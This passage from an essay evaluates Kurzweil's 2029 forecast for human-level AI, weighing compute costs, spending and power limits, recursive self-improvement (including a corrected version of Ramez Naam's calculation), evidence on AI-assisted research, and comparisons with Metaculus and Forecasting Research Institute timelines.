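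Kurzweil could rightly reply that the spending was possible only because computing had already become so cheap. At 2005 prices, the computation for Grok 4 would have cost more than $5 trillion. The long fall in prices made this kind of AI affordable in the early twenty-first century. But the rapid progress since 2020 came mostly from things left out of his chart of how much computing $1,000 buys. He did include growing resources in the equations behind his law of accelerating returns, but the hardware date behind his 2029 forecast assumes a fixed budget.

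### Can a trend run through the event it predicts?

In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil said that the computation a dollar buys had grown a trillionfold in a century, and that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars had affected that growth. If AI depended on that trend alone, one might extend it with some confidence. But AI also depends on growth in spending, which is much easier to interrupt. If the cost of the largest training run kept growing three- to fourfold a year from $490 million, it would reach a trillion dollars in 2031 or 2032, which few companies or governments could pay. If spending then stopped growing, effective computation would grow about four- to fivefold a year instead of 14-fold, even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

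Electricity could impose a limit around the same time. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, projected that the largest training run would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* listed the largest one in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 0.95 gigawatts. Developers can also choose to stop. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A pause of a few months matters much more to a forecast for 2029 than to one for 2045. Limits on money and power matter more to the 2045 forecast, because they are likely to become severe after 2029 but well before 2045.

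Machines that do AI research could speed the trend up. Kurzweil expects each generation of AI to design a better one. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, challenged this step in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. Goertzel found McDermott's case against self-improving AI unconvincing. The dispute depends on Kurzweil's premise, which he rarely states, that progress won't level off. Even if every AI can improve on its designer, the improvements could get smaller each time, and AI's abilities could approach a limit.

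The technology writer Ramez Naam tried to put numbers on this, in a passage that Gwern quotes. Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. He concludes that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could only design a successor 70 percent as intelligent as itself. But this doesn't follow from his assumptions. If a team of intelligence 1 can build an AI of intelligence 2, then it can handle a difficulty of 2² = 4. The AI can do twice as much, so it can handle a difficulty of 8 and build a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.8. In general, if X is the intelligence of one generation, the next one has

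X_next = 2√X

The sequence is 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and so on, and it never passes 4. Naam is therefore right that intelligence wouldn't grow without limit under these assumptions, though each AI is more intelligent than its designer. If difficulty grew only in proportion to intelligence, each generation would be twice as intelligent as the last, without limit. Nobody has measured which assumption about difficulty is closer to the truth. Even with a ceiling of 4, the machines would surpass the people who built the first one.

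Feedback of this kind already exists in the chip industry. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* gives the example of Intel, whose growth still slowed as the company got larger, so feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration. But people still did the hardest parts of the design, and Kurzweil's argument is about what happens when they no longer have to.

Developers are beginning to collect evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic, Claude's developer, estimated in a September 2026 post that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the estimate. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable outside test, in which AI agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished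 papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. General measures of AI progress also show no clear acceleration during 2026, so any effect on the overall pace is still small or too recent to see. Research agents also need chips for their experiments, and more agents would compete for the same hardware.

### How does 2029 compare with other forecasts?

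Forecasters who don't use Kurzweil's curve give dates on both sides of 2029. In late July 2026, Metaculus users' combined forecasts were August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first "general" AI. Each forecast came from about 1,800 to 1,900 people. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median date for AGI of 2050 from a panel of experts and 2047 from a group of people with strong forecasting records, in both cases assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

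| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a text-based Turing test, a school mathematics exam, a language test and a video game | 2028 |
| Kurzweil | AI can do everything that any human being can do | 2029 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | 2032 |
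| Forecasting Research Institute, strong forecasters | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

Kurzweil has the most demanding definition in the table and almost the earliest date. A machine could meet either Metaculus definition and still fall far short of his, so the Metaculus dates of 2028 and 2032 support his forecast of 2029 less than their closeness to it suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out most physical work, yet its forecasters expect machines to meet it about two decades after Kurzweil's date.

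There is also some reason to doubt the later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its typical expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Some people in the industry expect much faster progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 60 percent chance that an AI will build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). Clark knows the technology well, but his company benefits if people believe him. An AI that can build its successor might still be unable to do many other things that people can.

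Even small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and those researchers gave an even chance of this by 2047. Others, asked the same question about every occupation, gave 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same.
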